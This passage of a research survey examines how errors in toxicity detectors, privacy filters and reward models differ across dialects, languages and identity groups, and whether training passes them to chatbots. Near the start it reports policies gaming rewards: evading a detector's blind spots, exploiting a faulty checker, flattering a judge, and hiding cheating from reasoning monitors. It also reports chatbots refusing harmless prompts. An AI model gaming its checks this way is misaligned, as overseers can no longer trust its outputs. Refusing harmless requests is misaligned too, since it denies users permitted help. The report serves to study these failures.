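Training a neural network to make one name less likely also affects other names, which the formula ignores by treating every answer separately. A policy penalised for revealing thousands of names the detector recognises may therefore stop revealing names in general, including those the detector misses.

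The Qwen Team's experiment suggests that training on harmful prompts can also make a chatbot refuse harmless ones. All the training prompts were harmful, but the test included 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones. If the 96.6% refusal rate covers the whole test, the chatbot must have refused at least 130 of the harmless prompts.

Generalisation is more likely if the policy recognises names that the detector misses, which is plausible because general language models find more names than most small detectors. If generalisation halved the leaks of missed names in both groups, the leak rate would fall from 1.3% to 0.6% in group A and from 7.1% to 3.7% in group B. The gap would shrink from 5.8 to 3.1 percentage points, but group B's rate would still be about six times group A's. To reduce that ratio, generalisation would have to cut the leaks of missed names by a larger proportion in group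 B than in group A.

However, the scoring works against generalisation. If four of eight answers leak a name and the detector catches only two, the two missed leaks score as well as the harmless answers and above the group's average, so training makes those leaks more likely. With enough such examples, the policy can learn which leaks the detector misses.

A policy can also shift its harmful answers towards forms the detector misses. For example, a policy that gives full names might switch to initials, which Privacy Filter may miss, and one that writes abuse in Hindi might switch to Latin letters, in which Qwen3Guard misses most implicit hate. If half the caught leaks in group B took such a form and none did in group A, group B's leak rate would be 14.2%, eleven times group A's.

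Policies learn to exploit mistakes of this kind. Gupta and Joshi describe an arithmetic experiment in which the checker wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python". The share of correct answers fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When the checker made this mistake only half the time, the policy did not exploit it. The damage depended on how much reward the trick earned and how often the policy already used it. By that measure, the groups a detector works worst for are the most exposed, because the policy's answers about them or in their language already often contain leaks or abuse that go unpunished.

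Simple detectors are especially easy to satisfy. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) found that a reward based on matching keywords nearly reached its maximum within the first few training steps, though the answers had not really improved. The team replaced that reward with a language model judge, but such judges have weaknesses too. One policy in Gupta and Joshi's survey learned to begin 94% of its answers with "Thought Process:", a phrase its judge tended to approve.

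An anonymiser can deceive its attacker in a subtler way. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh tried a reward that, like AgentStealth's, penalised only correct guesses. The policy learned to reword clues just enough to mislead the attacker it was trained against. On the harder texts, GLM-5 could still infer 43.0% of the facts, compared with 37.7% when the reward penalised every confident guess.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run in which a penalty reached the model's written reasoning. Words associated with cheating became 61% less common, but the share of cheating that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

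Generalisation and evasion can happen in the same training run, and the formula cannot predict which will have more effect. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026) proposes a way to measure the separate pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. Applying this method to leaks in each group could show whether a policy is learning to protect names or only to avoid the detector.

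A fixed detector's error rates can also change during training, because the policy's answers change. Gupta and Joshi report that one automatic checker correctly rejected 68% of the wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one. Recall that was 95% before training may therefore be lower on the answers the policy writes near the end, and it could drop more in some languages than in others.

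## Reward models: how dialect and group change the score

Toxicity classifiers and guard models check a text for particular faults. A reward model scores an answer's overall quality, so a dialect, a language or a remark about who is speaking can change the score even when the text contains nothing harmful.

### How a reward model learns from pairs of answers

To train a reward model, developers collect questions with two answers each, and people or programs choose the better answer. The developers then adapt an existing language model to output a single number and train it to score the chosen answer above the rejected one. Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, give the usual loss, which is the quantity that training tries to reduce:

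loss = −log σ(S(chosen) − S(rejected))

S is an answer's score, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns the difference between two scores into the probability that the chosen answer is better. If the chosen answer scores 1 point higher than the other, the probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If it scores 1 point lower, the probability is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31.

The training loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores. If a reward model added 5 points to the score of every Hindi answer, its loss on Hindi pairs would not change. Training on pairs therefore teaches a reward model to rank two answers to the same question, but does little to keep scores comparable between languages or dialects.

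Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024), in *M-RewardBench*, call models of this kind classifier reward models and describe two alternatives. A generative reward model is a general language model that writes a verdict on the answers. An implicit reward model is a chatbot that developers have trained directly on the pairs. Its score for an answer y to a question x shows how much more likely that training made the answer:

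score = log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

Researchers usually test reward models by accuracy, the share of answer pairs in which the better answer scores higher. Random guessing gives 50% accuracy. To test for bias, they write the same content in two dialects or languages and compare the scores.

A test of a reward model can put the dialect in the question, the answer or both, and the choice affects what the test shows about training. GRPO compares answers to the same question, so an equal shift in all their scores doesn't affect training, but a shift caused by an answer's own dialect does.

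### Questions and answers converted by rule

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on RewardBench, a public set of questions that each have a better and a worse answer. They removed programming questions, which left 1,843 items, and used software to convert the questions and answers into African American English. The software applied ten grammar rules and ten spelling rules that imitate pronunciation.

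All 17 models were less accurate on the converted text. The drops ranged from 1 to 7 percentage points and averaged 4, and 12 of the 17 drops were statistically significant. The accuracy of BTRM, a classifier reward model based on Qwen 2, fell from 82% to 75%.

Some of the errors concern safety. For the question "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", the better answer was a refusal and the worse one was "1234". A reward model called Matter scored the refusal higher in mainstream English, but it scored "1234" higher when the question became "What my partner iPhone PIN?" and the refusal was in converted English too. Other errors favored unnecessary refusals. Given converted answers to a question about how to "kill the lights in my room", BTRM scored a refusal above instructions for using the switch.

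These examples do not show how often such errors occur, because Mire and colleagues selected them. The conversion may also have caused some of the errors. It changed many words in the long refusal about the PIN, producing spellings such as "deh" for "the", but left "1234" unchanged. A reward model that penalized odd spelling would have lowered only the refusal's score. Speakers of African American English checked the spelling rules on social media posts and rated them 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning, but only 3.01 for how natural the results sounded.

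The researchers then compared the scores of matching texts directly, instead of asking which of two answers was better. They reported the difference as Cohen's d, the average difference divided by a measure of how much the scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 is a large one. All 17 models scored mainstream English higher on average than the converted text, with effects between 0.44 and 1.03.

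The results were mixed for 2,365 pairs written by people, most of which matched a tweet in African American English with a mainstream version. Six models scored the mainstream version higher, nine scored the African American English version higher, and two showed no significant difference. The effects ranged from 0.34 in favour of mainstream English to 0.65 in favour of African American English. The three strongest preferences for African American English came from implicit reward models. These texts did not come with prompts, so the researchers scored each one as an answer to an empty prompt, which is far from how developers use reward models.

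Another test changed only the answer's dialect. When the question had been converted to African American English, all 17 models scored the mainstream English answer higher than the converted one (effects of 0.34 to 0.85). A developer who trained a chatbot with one of these models would therefore tend to reward it for answering users of African American English in mainstream English. Some users may want that. Mire and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which speakers of African American English rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less trustworthy than one that used mainstream English.

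A shortage of African American English in the training data may contribute to the lower accuracy. The researchers sampled the training data of 13 of the 17 reward models (the other four had no public training data) and ran a dialect detection program that earlier studies had used on tweets and web pages. The average probability of African American English was between 0.05 and 0.08, compared with 0.39 for human-written examples of the dialect. But the converted answers scored only 0.10, up from 0.06 before conversion, so the program hardly detected the dialect in them either.

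### The same answer to a question in two dialects

In *The Dialect Tax* (August 2026), Elle had ten reward models from three developers score correct answers to 1,200 reasoning problems in programming, logic, mathematics and planning. Each problem was written in a mainstream version and an African American English version, and the models scored the identical answer after each.

Eight of the ten models gave the answer significantly different scores depending on the question's dialect. Five scored it higher after the mainstream English question, and three after the African American English one. Averaged over the ten models, scores were higher for mainstream English in programming and for African American English in logic and planning, with no significant difference in mathematics. The effects were small, at 0.25 or less.

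Elle also scored single tokens as answers to the question "What, in one word or subword, is the greatest thing ever?" Some tokens appeared only in the dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", and others only in the mainstream texts, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". For African American English, nine of the ten models gave the dialect tokens higher average scores than the mainstream tokens. This rules out the simple explanation that reward models score the dialect's words lower wherever they appear. It is weaker evidence about whole texts, because "Calculate" is an odd answer to that question in any dialect.

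Researchers have also looked for the source of dialect gaps in language models themselves. Tokenisers split African American English into slightly more pieces, an average of 0.07 extra tokens per word. To test whether this mattered, Elle made nine chatbots read the problems one character at a time. The accuracy gap between dialects widened in five and narrowed in four, so the way a chatbot splits its input does not explain the gap.

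Another test compared gradients, the directions in which training on a text would change a model's parameters. On a scale where 1 means the same direction, two versions of one problem in different dialects averaged 0.35, while two unrelated mainstream problems averaged 0.57. Deleting 15% of a problem's characters at random gave 0.36. Models may therefore learn rather different things from the same content in two dialects. However, the unrelated problems came from only seven collections, so shared formats may explain some of their similarity.

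Elle trained no models, so the study cannot show when in training a dialect gap arises, or whether a reward model's bias reaches the chatbots trained with it.

### Why the two dialect studies disagree

The studies measured different things:

| Test | What changed dialect | Models favouring mainstream English | Models favouring African American English | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
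| Mire, text converted by rule | Answers to general questions | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Mire, text written by people | Short texts with no question | 6 | 9 | 2 |
| Elle, reasoning problems | The question only | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The unanimous result comes from the converted set, which has the least natural text. In that set, the African American English is the altered version, whereas in most of the human-written pairs, the tweet in African American English is the original and the mainstream version is the rewrite. Reward models that scored original text above altered text, whatever the dialect, would produce much of this pattern, but nobody has tested that explanation directly.

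The tasks also differ. A reward model may lower its score when a chatbot's answer is informal, but not when the answer is correct and only the question is informal. The models differ too, as Mire and colleagues included five implicit reward models and Elle tested a later group. That later group included two reward models that the Allen Institute for AI had built from versions of the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The one built from the base version favoured mainstream questions, and the one built from the chatbot version favoured those in African American English.

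Together, the studies show that dialect changes most reward models' scores even when the meaning stays the same, and that reward models rank answers less accurately in text that rules have converted into dialect. They do not show that reward models generally penalise African American English as people write it. Testing that would require human-written questions with better and worse answers in both dialects, which Mire and colleagues also recommend.

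The two studies also have different implications for training. Mire and colleagues' fixed-question test compared answers with each other, as GRPO does, so the preference for mainstream answers could shape a chatbot. The differences that Elle found would cancel out in such a comparison if they applied equally to every answer to a question, but Elle scored only the correct answer, so it is unknown whether they do. The differences would still matter if a developer compared scores between questions, for example by keeping only the conversations that scored above a threshold as training data.

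### Statements of identity

Kumar and colleagues tested how statements about the speaker, rather than dialect, affect the score. They put a short sentence such as "I am a woman." before an answer and compared the result with the same answer preceded by a different sentence or by none. An unbiased reward model would choose each version half the time.

One reward model, based on Llama 2, was trained on a legal advice forum on Reddit, where upvotes showed which of two comments readers preferred. It scored answers beginning "I am a woman." higher than identical answers without that sentence 98.8% of the time, and higher than those beginning "I am a man." 90% of the time. Answers beginning "I am black." scored higher than those beginning "I am white." in 79% of cases.

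These preferences could outweigh the quality of the comment. The model normally identified the better comment 79% of the time. When the researchers added "I am a woman." only to the worse comment, accuracy fell by 18 percentage points.

The direction of the effect depended on the training data. Reward models trained on Reddit comments favoured women over men and tended to favour Black speakers over white ones. Those trained on Anthropic's preference data, in which a language model wrote the answers, usually preferred answers with no statement of identity, and tended to favour "white" over "black". People giving advice on Reddit might mention who they are because they have relevant experience, and readers might reward that, but the same statement is out of place in a chatbot's answer. The experiment shows how easily a reward model picks up such cues. It is weak evidence of how a chatbot would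 treat women or Black users, because the statements were placed before the answers, not before the users' questions.

### Preferences inherited from the starting model

Bias in a reward model could come from the preference data or from the starting language model. Kumar and colleagues attribute it mainly to the data. Before reward training, their starting models had different preferences. Flan-T5, for example, favoured "white" over "hispanic", while Falcon did the reverse. After training on the Reddit data, their preferences were similar. Adding random statements of identity to the training pairs also reduced the bias.

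*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) found that the language model a reward model is built on can have a lasting influence on its scores. Ten reward models scored words as answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Meta's Llama ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than models built on Google's Gemma did, while the Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships, such as "love", higher. The same difference appeared in the probabilities that the original Llama and Gemma models gave these words before any reward training.

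The researchers trained reward models from Llama and Gemma on the same preference data to separate the two influences. With about 77,000 pairs, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. With a different dataset, removing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 pairs. Reward models based on Qwen still differed from the other two after that much training.

Both explanations can be right. If many pairs show the same preference, the preference data may override the starting model's tendencies, as the Reddit comments apparently did for statements of identity. If the data contain few relevant examples, those tendencies may survive. This may happen with African American English, which is rare in preference data, but Christian and colleagues studied values and did not test dialects.

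### Accuracy in 23 languages

Gureja and colleagues used Google Translate to translate RewardBench into 22 languages besides English. People then checked the translations and removed items that had serious errors or depended on English. Average accuracy across all the reward models tested was highest in Portuguese (68.7%) and lowest in Arabic (62.8%).

The gap between languages was much larger in some models than in others. These are results for four of the ten best (accuracy, %):

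| Language | GPT-4 Turbo (generative) | URM, based on Llama 3.1 (classifier) | BTRM, based on Qwen 2 (classifier) | Tülu 2 (implicit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | 83.9 | 79.4 | 75.5 | 73.4 |
| Spanish | 84.7 | 79.8 | 75.4 | 72.1 |
| Chinese | 83.1 | 79.0 | 72.0 | 69.3 |
| Arabic | 83.7 | 76.7 | 70.4 | 63.7 |
| Greek | 82.7 | 73.3 | 60.5 | 63.5 |
| Hebrew | 82.4 | 64.0 | 70.3 | 59.8 |
| Hindi | 83.2 | 72.9 | 60.9 | 59.4 |
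| Persian | 81.9 | 74.2 | 64.4 | 57.5 |

GPT-4 Turbo's scores across all 22 languages differed by at most 3.3 points, which is close to what chance could produce with about 2,900 items per language. Tülu 2's scores differed by as much as 16 points, and its score in Persian was not far above guessing. On average, generative reward models scored 3% lower in the other languages than in English, while the other two kinds scored more than 8% lower. On the safety questions alone, the ten best models lost about 6 points on average, and BTRM and Tülu 2 lost more than 11.

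Translation accounts for some of the loss, since a better translation program raised accuracy by 1 to 3 points. Native speakers who checked a sample agreed with the official choice of the better answer 94% of the time in Hindi and 98% in Spanish, so disputed labels explain only a little of the gap.

Later work has extended these tests. *mR3* (2025) presents a family of multilingual reward models and notes that few such models exist. *Lost in Translation* (2026), a test for models that judge answers about images, adds Bengali and Kazakh because none of the original 23 languages counts as low-resource. So the average gaps above may understate the problem for languages with very little training text.

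### Higher scores in languages with less data

A reward model can rank answers well in every language and still give higher scores to answers in some languages than in others. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, gave four classifier reward models and four generative ones the same RewardBench questions and answers in 23 languages. Answers in Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic tended to receive the highest scores, and those in English, French and Italian the lowest. The classifier models' average scores tended to be higher for languages with a smaller share of web text (rank correlation of −0.81).

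This difference appears under a shared threshold but not in accuracy. On the safety questions, a reward model from the company Skywork ranked 93% of English pairs and 87% of Ukrainian pairs correctly. With one threshold for all languages, set at the middle of the model's scores, 23% of the English answers and 67% of the Ukrainian ones passed. One question asked why free speech leads to hate speech. The worse answer, which accepted the question's premise, scored −4.51 in English and failed, while its Ukrainian translation scored 3.57 and passed.

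These acceptance rates combine good and bad answers, so they do not measure missed harm. A threshold this strict in English would also reject many good English answers. Still, an operator who used it as a safety filter would give Ukrainian speakers less protection from bad answers.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that reward models give higher scores when they are less certain. Across languages, scores did rise with surprisal, a measure of how improbable a text is under the model. Within a single language, however, texts with higher surprisal often scored lower, and the language still helped to predict the score after the researchers controlled for surprisal. The training loss may partly explain the differences between languages, since it does not penalise a reward model for scoring one language higher than another.

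Zhou and colleagues warn that a chatbot able to choose its language could learn to switch languages to earn higher rewards. They translated each question along with its answer, so they did not test whether a Hindi answer to an English question would score higher than an English one.

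## Experiments that trained a model and then compared groups

Errors in a detector or reward model affect a chatbot's users only if training passes them on to the chatbot. Researchers can estimate the size of this effect by calculation, but to measure it they must train or steer a model and then test it separately for each group. The few published experiments show that training often changes a model more for some groups than for others, but they give much weaker evidence that detector errors are the cause.

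### Detoxified models in 2021

In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tested four ways of making GPT-2 less toxic. DAPT trained the model further on harmless comments. PPLM used a toxicity classifier to steer the model during generation, and GeDi used a smaller language model to do the same. The fourth method generated ten continuations and kept the one that a classifier rated least toxic. All four used the same labelled collection of online comments, but only DAPT changed GPT-2's parameters.

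The researchers measured side effects with perplexity, which is high when a model assigns a text low probability. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. The test texts were harmless tweets in African American English, versions of the same tweets in white-aligned English, and harmless tweets with identity words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

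PPLM raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on the white-aligned tweets and 4.3 on the tweets with identity words. Before any detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high for African American English as for white-aligned English. As the researchers strengthened GeDi, that ratio rose to about 400.

Crowdworkers also compared the detoxified models' continuations of 100 half-finished tweets, 50 in each dialect, with GPT-2's. The detoxified models' continuations were less toxic but usually worse written, and quality fell further when the tweet was in African American English. Crowdworkers judged GeDi's continuation more on topic than GPT-2's half as often for tweets in African American English as for tweets in white-aligned English.

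Xu and colleagues attribute this to spurious correlations in the labelled comments, which also lead toxicity classifiers to flag the dialect and identity words. A method that steers a model away from comments labelled toxic also steers it away from the dialect and those words.

This explanation fits the results, but the researchers did not repeat the experiment with corrected labels. Another possible cause is that the methods were trained on news-site comments but tested on tweets. Xu and colleagues think this mismatch explains part of the general loss. If the comments contained little African American English, the mismatch could have hurt that dialect most, even with perfect labels.

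*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind, 2021) came closer to isolating the detector's effect. The researchers trained four models with 1.4 billion parameters from scratch, all for the same number of steps. One used all of C4, and the other three used only documents that Perspective scored no higher than 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05. Those limits kept 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents, respectively.

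Filtering raised the loss (the logarithm of perplexity) on every group's text. The loss rose more on tweets in African American English than on white-aligned tweets, and more on Wikipedia sentences about actresses than on those about actors. The unfiltered model's losses on the sentences about actresses and actors were almost equal, at 3.414 and 3.412. Among ethnic groups, the loss rose most on text about Hispanic Americans, although the unfiltered model's loss had been lowest on that text.

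The models differed only in the filter, so the filter probably caused these gaps. However, the experiment does not show how much of the damage came from false flags, because even a filter that made no mistakes would remove more of one group's text if more of that text were toxic.

Welbl and colleagues then had the models continue tweets in both dialects. They counted how often Perspective rated at least one of 25 continuations toxic, and asked people to rate 100 continuations for each model and dialect.

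| Model | Measure | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | Perspective, at least one toxic | 72% | 59% |
| Strictest filter | Perspective, at least one toxic | 22% | 14% |
| Unfiltered | People's average rating (0 to 1) | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Strictest filter | People's average rating (0 to 1) | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Perspective still scored the filtered model's continuations as more toxic when the prompts were in African American English. The human raters found no clear difference between the dialects, although 100 continuations are too few to rule out a moderate one. Much of the apparent gap may therefore have come from the detector rather than the model. Perspective's weakness with identity words also affected its scores. In another test of the same filtered model, 30% of the continuations that Perspective scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

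Both studies are dated, since their models were far smaller and less capable than current ones. Dan and colleagues still cited both in 2026 when discussing how toxicity filters can misjudge or suppress dialects. Later experiments on Llama, Mistral and Qwen models have again found that training can widen differences between groups. But those experiments used preference data, reward models or example answers instead of a toxicity filter, so they do not confirm that filtering would harm a current model's African American English as much as it harmed the older models'.

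### Rewards for tailoring an answer to the group

In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (October 2026), Demir, Shen and colleagues reported an experiment with a biased reward model. They built pairs of prompts that differed only in a word for race or gender, such as a question about saving money from "a white person" or "a black person". In about 1,700 of the pairs, both versions should have received the same advice.

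The researchers first tested the Skywork reward model. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and the reward model scored each answer twice, once after each version of the prompt. They kept only answers that would read the same if the words for race or gender were swapped, so any difference in score had to come from the prompt.

Extra reward for the same answer after the white or male prompt:

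| Pair | All answers | Answers written for the white or male prompt | Answers written for the Black or female prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| White and Black | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Male and female | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.09 |

The white version of a prompt earned the higher score in 69% of comparisons, and the male version in 74%. The average advantage of 0.24 cancels out in GRPO, so this result is less worrying than it looks.

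The difference between the last two columns does affect training. An answer gained 0.33 from the white prompt if the model had written it for that prompt, but only 0.15 if the model had written it for the Black prompt. Half of that difference, about 0.09, is a bonus for suiting the group in the prompt. For gender, the bonus is about 0.15. GRPO can therefore reward a model for tailoring its answers to race and gender even when they are irrelevant.

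Demir and colleagues then trained the Qwen3 model with GRPO for 1,000 steps. As intended, its answers to prompts that mentioned no group earned higher rewards than before. But its yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, came to depend more on race and gender. Three language models that judged its open-ended answers also scored it lower than before training on keeping advice, tone and assumptions about ability the same across groups, and on avoiding needless remarks about the group.

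The reward model's own scores changed in the same direction. For each group's prompt, the researchers compared the scores of answers written for that group with those of answers written for the other group, after swapping the words for race or gender in the other group's answers. Before training, the two sets scored about the same. After training, the answers written for the prompt's own group scored higher.

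BBQ, a multiple-choice test of stereotypes, did not detect the problem. The model scored as less biased after reinforcement learning than before it.

The answers to the savings question are an example of the differences. They come from a model that the researchers trained with an extra penalty for treating the two versions differently. The model advised the white user to pay off debt and find more sources of income. It left out both points for the Black user and instead recommended mentors and help from Black-led nonprofits and churches.

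The experiment shows that reinforcement learning with this reward model increased differences that were small at the start. It is weaker evidence that the tailoring bonus caused the increase. The starting model had learned to answer questions only from conversations that mentioned no people, so it had little practice using personal details. Learning to follow prompts more closely might have made it react to race and gender even with an unbiased reward. Training the same starting model with an unbiased reward and comparing the results would settle this. The judges' scores are also noisy. Their agreement was only 0.26, where 1 is perfect, partly because most ratings were close to the maximum.

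### A reward bias that did not reach the chatbot

A bias in the reward model does not always carry over to the model trained with it. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, examined the reward model behind Starling, an open chatbot based on Mistral. They took 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, and had the reward model score each of 181 countries as the answer. On average, it scored the United States above nearly every other country. Its ranking closely matched American opinion polls, with a rank correlation of 0.93 for a 2017 poll.

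The chatbot trained with this reward model did not adopt its ranking of countries. When Ryan and colleagues ranked the countries by the probability the chatbot assigned to each answer, the result resembled the original Mistral model's ranking. They suggest that the training prompts rarely asked for opinions about countries, so the reward had no chance to change the chatbot's opinions. The Skywork experiment fits this explanation because every training prompt there mentioned race or gender, but the two studies also differ in many other ways.

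Ryan and colleagues also found a large gap between varieties of English, but most of it appeared before any reward was involved. They gave nine models transcripts of a game in which one player describes a secret word and another guesses it. The players spoke American, Indian or Nigerian English, and the models had to name the word from the conversation.

Before training as chatbots, the Llama 2 and Mistral models solved only about 5% and 8% of the games, with differences of about one percentage point between countries. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, helped with all three varieties but not equally:

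| Fine-tuned version of Mistral | Gain in American English | Gain in Nigerian English | Gain in Indian English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral SFT | 29.3 points | 20.3 points | 15.2 points |
| OpenChat | 36.3 points | 27.9 points | 20.3 points |

The largest gap between varieties was 17.1 points. Later preference training changed the results much less, although one model, Zephyr, improved significantly only in American English.

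A model that fails almost every game has little room to show a difference, so the small gap at the start is not good evidence that the models understood the three varieties equally well. Fine-tuning may have exposed a gap that was already there. Ryan and colleagues compared models that other developers had released rather than training their own, so they could not identify which feature of the fine-tuning was responsible. Still, their results are a reason to test the earlier training stages before blaming a chatbot's dialect gap on its reward model.

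### Covert prejudice against a dialect

A chatbot can avoid saying anything negative about Black people and still judge a person by their dialect. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, introduced a way to measure this, called matched guise probing. They showed a model a sentence such as "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", or its equivalent in standard English, and asked what the speaker was like. The prompt never mentioned race. For each trait, such as "intelligent" or "lazy", the method compares the model's predictions for the two dialects:

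association score = average of log [p(trait | African American English) / p(trait | standard English)]

A score of 0 means dialect makes no difference, while a score of 0.7 means the model assigns the trait about twice the probability after African American English.

The researchers tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The traits that the models linked most strongly to African American English were more negative than any stereotype of African Americans that psychologists had recorded in surveys since 1933. The strongest associations were much more favourable when prompts named African Americans. In GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback, they were all positive when prompts named the group and all negative when prompts only used the dialect. The models also matched speakers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs and chose the death penalty for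 them more often in invented murder trials.

Hofmann and colleagues concluded that training on human feedback hides racism without removing it. But they tested finished models, which differ in more than their feedback training. Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, therefore measured the same model before and after training. They trained Llama 3 8B on Anthropic's preference data on helpful and harmless answers, using three methods. DPO and ORPO train directly on pairs of answers, while RLOO uses reinforcement learning with a separate reward model.

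None of the methods changed the covert pattern much. Before and after training, Llama 3 linked both very unfavourable and very favourable traits to African American English and neutral ones to standard English. Open associations with racial groups changed more. Training for three times as long or on two other preference datasets did not remove the covert bias. Mistral began with a different pattern and also largely kept it.

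DPO changed the associations between dialect and traits less when fine-tuning on example answers came first. Without that step, DPO raised the average trait score by 0.175 on texts with matching meanings, so a typical trait became about 19% more likely after African American English relative to standard English. With fine-tuning first, the score rose by 0.053. These averages combine good and bad traits, so a rise does not necessarily mean more prejudice.

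Barnhart and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 translate about 75,000 of the preference examples into African American English. Training on the translations moved the scores further towards the dialect on texts with different meanings, but the overall pattern of bias remained. The preferences concerned harmful answers, not judgements about speakers, so training on them did little to penalise biased associations with speakers. The training also updated only a small set of added parameters. The study shows that ordinary preference training can leave covert bias in place, but it does not show that an error in the preference data caused that bias.

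Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, found a larger change when they compared the original 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 with Meta's chatbot version. Agreement with openly racist statements fell from 49.6% in the original to 8.1% in the chatbot version. But when the models had to pair the words "black" and "white" with items such as a wallet and a revolver, the share of pairings linking "black" to the negative item rose from 64.1% to 91.4%. Random pairing would give 50%.

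Sun and colleagues argue that the chatbot processes "black" as a colour rather than a race in these prompts, so its safeguards do not activate. To support this, they inserted internal signals from a prompt about race into a smaller Llama 3 chatbot, which reduced the biased pairings from 97.3% to 71.2%.

But if the chatbot treats the word as a colour, some of the measured bias may come from associations with the colour rather than with people. The 70-billion-parameter chatbot made the biased pairing 93.6% of the time when the prompt said the words were colours, and 38.5% of the time when the prompt used first names such as DeShawn and Jake. The comparison also covers all of Meta's post-training at once, so it does not show which signal caused the change.

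### Detoxification in English that reached other languages

The best evidence that trained models don't simply inherit language gaps comes from Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*. They trained six models with DPO on 24,576 pairs of English continuations, one toxic and one harmless. They gave the models prompts likely to provoke abuse, in 17 languages, and generated 25 short continuations of each prompt. The table gives the share of prompts for which Perspective rated at least one continuation toxic, averaged over the languages.

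| Model | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| mGPT, 1.3 billion parameters | 46.8 | 3.9 |
| BLOOM, 1.7 billion | 45.6 | 6.3 |
| BLOOM, 7.1 billion | 49.2 | 14.5 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 55.5 | 21.4 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 64.2 | 20.1 |
| Aya-23, 8 billion | 56.8 | 23.2 |

The larger models probably improved less because the researchers adjusted under 2% of their parameters. All the models became somewhat less fluent.

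Li and colleagues explain the transfer by showing that mGPT uses some of the same neurons for toxic language in different languages. They identified 36 neurons, out of 196,608, that promoted toxic words. Reducing the activity of those neurons, without any training, lowered the average toxicity score across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. DPO on English text also made these neurons less active in the other languages.

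After English safety training, mGPT's toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, the four languages with the least text in its pretraining data, and most in languages such as Spanish, Dutch and German. Toxicity tended to fall more in languages whose sentences the model could better match with their English equivalents (correlation 0.73). English safety training therefore helps less in languages the model represents poorly, even if no detector has made an error in those languages.

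Li and colleagues tested only languages that Perspective supports, which leaves out those with the least data. Any abuse that Perspective misses would also make the improvement look larger than it was. They did not analyse culture-specific insults, which English training examples may do little to suppress.

Not every kind of safety training transfers this well. Li and colleagues cite earlier studies in which training a model to refuse malicious requests carried over poorly to other languages, including Chinese. The effects of harmful training can also spread between languages. Dan and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which fine-tuning a model on a small toxic dataset in one language made it unsafe in others.

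### The missing experiment

English-only training resembles using a detector that works in English and catches nothing in any other language. Toxicity still fell in the other languages, so a gap in a detector's recall does not necessarily produce an equally large gap in the trained model. But the comparison is incomplete because the training pairs contained no Hindi, so nothing in them rewarded Hindi abuse. If a developer trained a model on Hindi prompts with a detector that missed Hindi abuse, abusive answers would score as high as harmless ones, which could undo some of the transfer from English.

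A direct test would change only the detector's recall for one group and then measure the trained model. None of these studies did that, and no published experiment is known to have done so. Mire and colleagues noted in 2025 that little was known about how much preference data and reward models contribute to bias against African American English.

Personal names would suit such an experiment, because researchers could give the model invented names and know exactly when an answer revealed one. The detector could be a program that has the full list of names but deliberately misses some leaks. It would catch 95% of leaks for both groups in one run, and 95% for group A and 70% for group B in another, with the same false flag rate. A third run would swap the groups, in case one group's names were harder for the model to protect for some other reason. The researchers would repeat each run with different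 random seeds and use the complete list to count the remaining leaks.

In the earlier worked example, the same recall figures led to final leak rates of 1.3% for group A and 7.1% for group B. A smaller gap in the experiment would suggest generalisation, and a larger one would suggest evasion. The researchers could also test how much the results depend on whether the detector's misses are scattered or always fall on the same names.

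## Ways to reduce the disparity and what each costs

A detector's errors harm people when they cause a service to block harmless messages or let abuse through, even if training passes none of those errors on to the finished model. Developers can change the detector's training data, its threshold, the reward used in later training, or the system around the detector. Most of these remedies either need labelled text in languages that have little of it or reduce one kind of error by increasing the other.

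### Balancing harmful and harmless examples

*HaloGuard 1.0* reports that a guard trained only on English missed far more harmful requests in translation than in English. The developers first tried translating only the harmful training examples, but the guard then learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm. It flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as harmful with near certainty.

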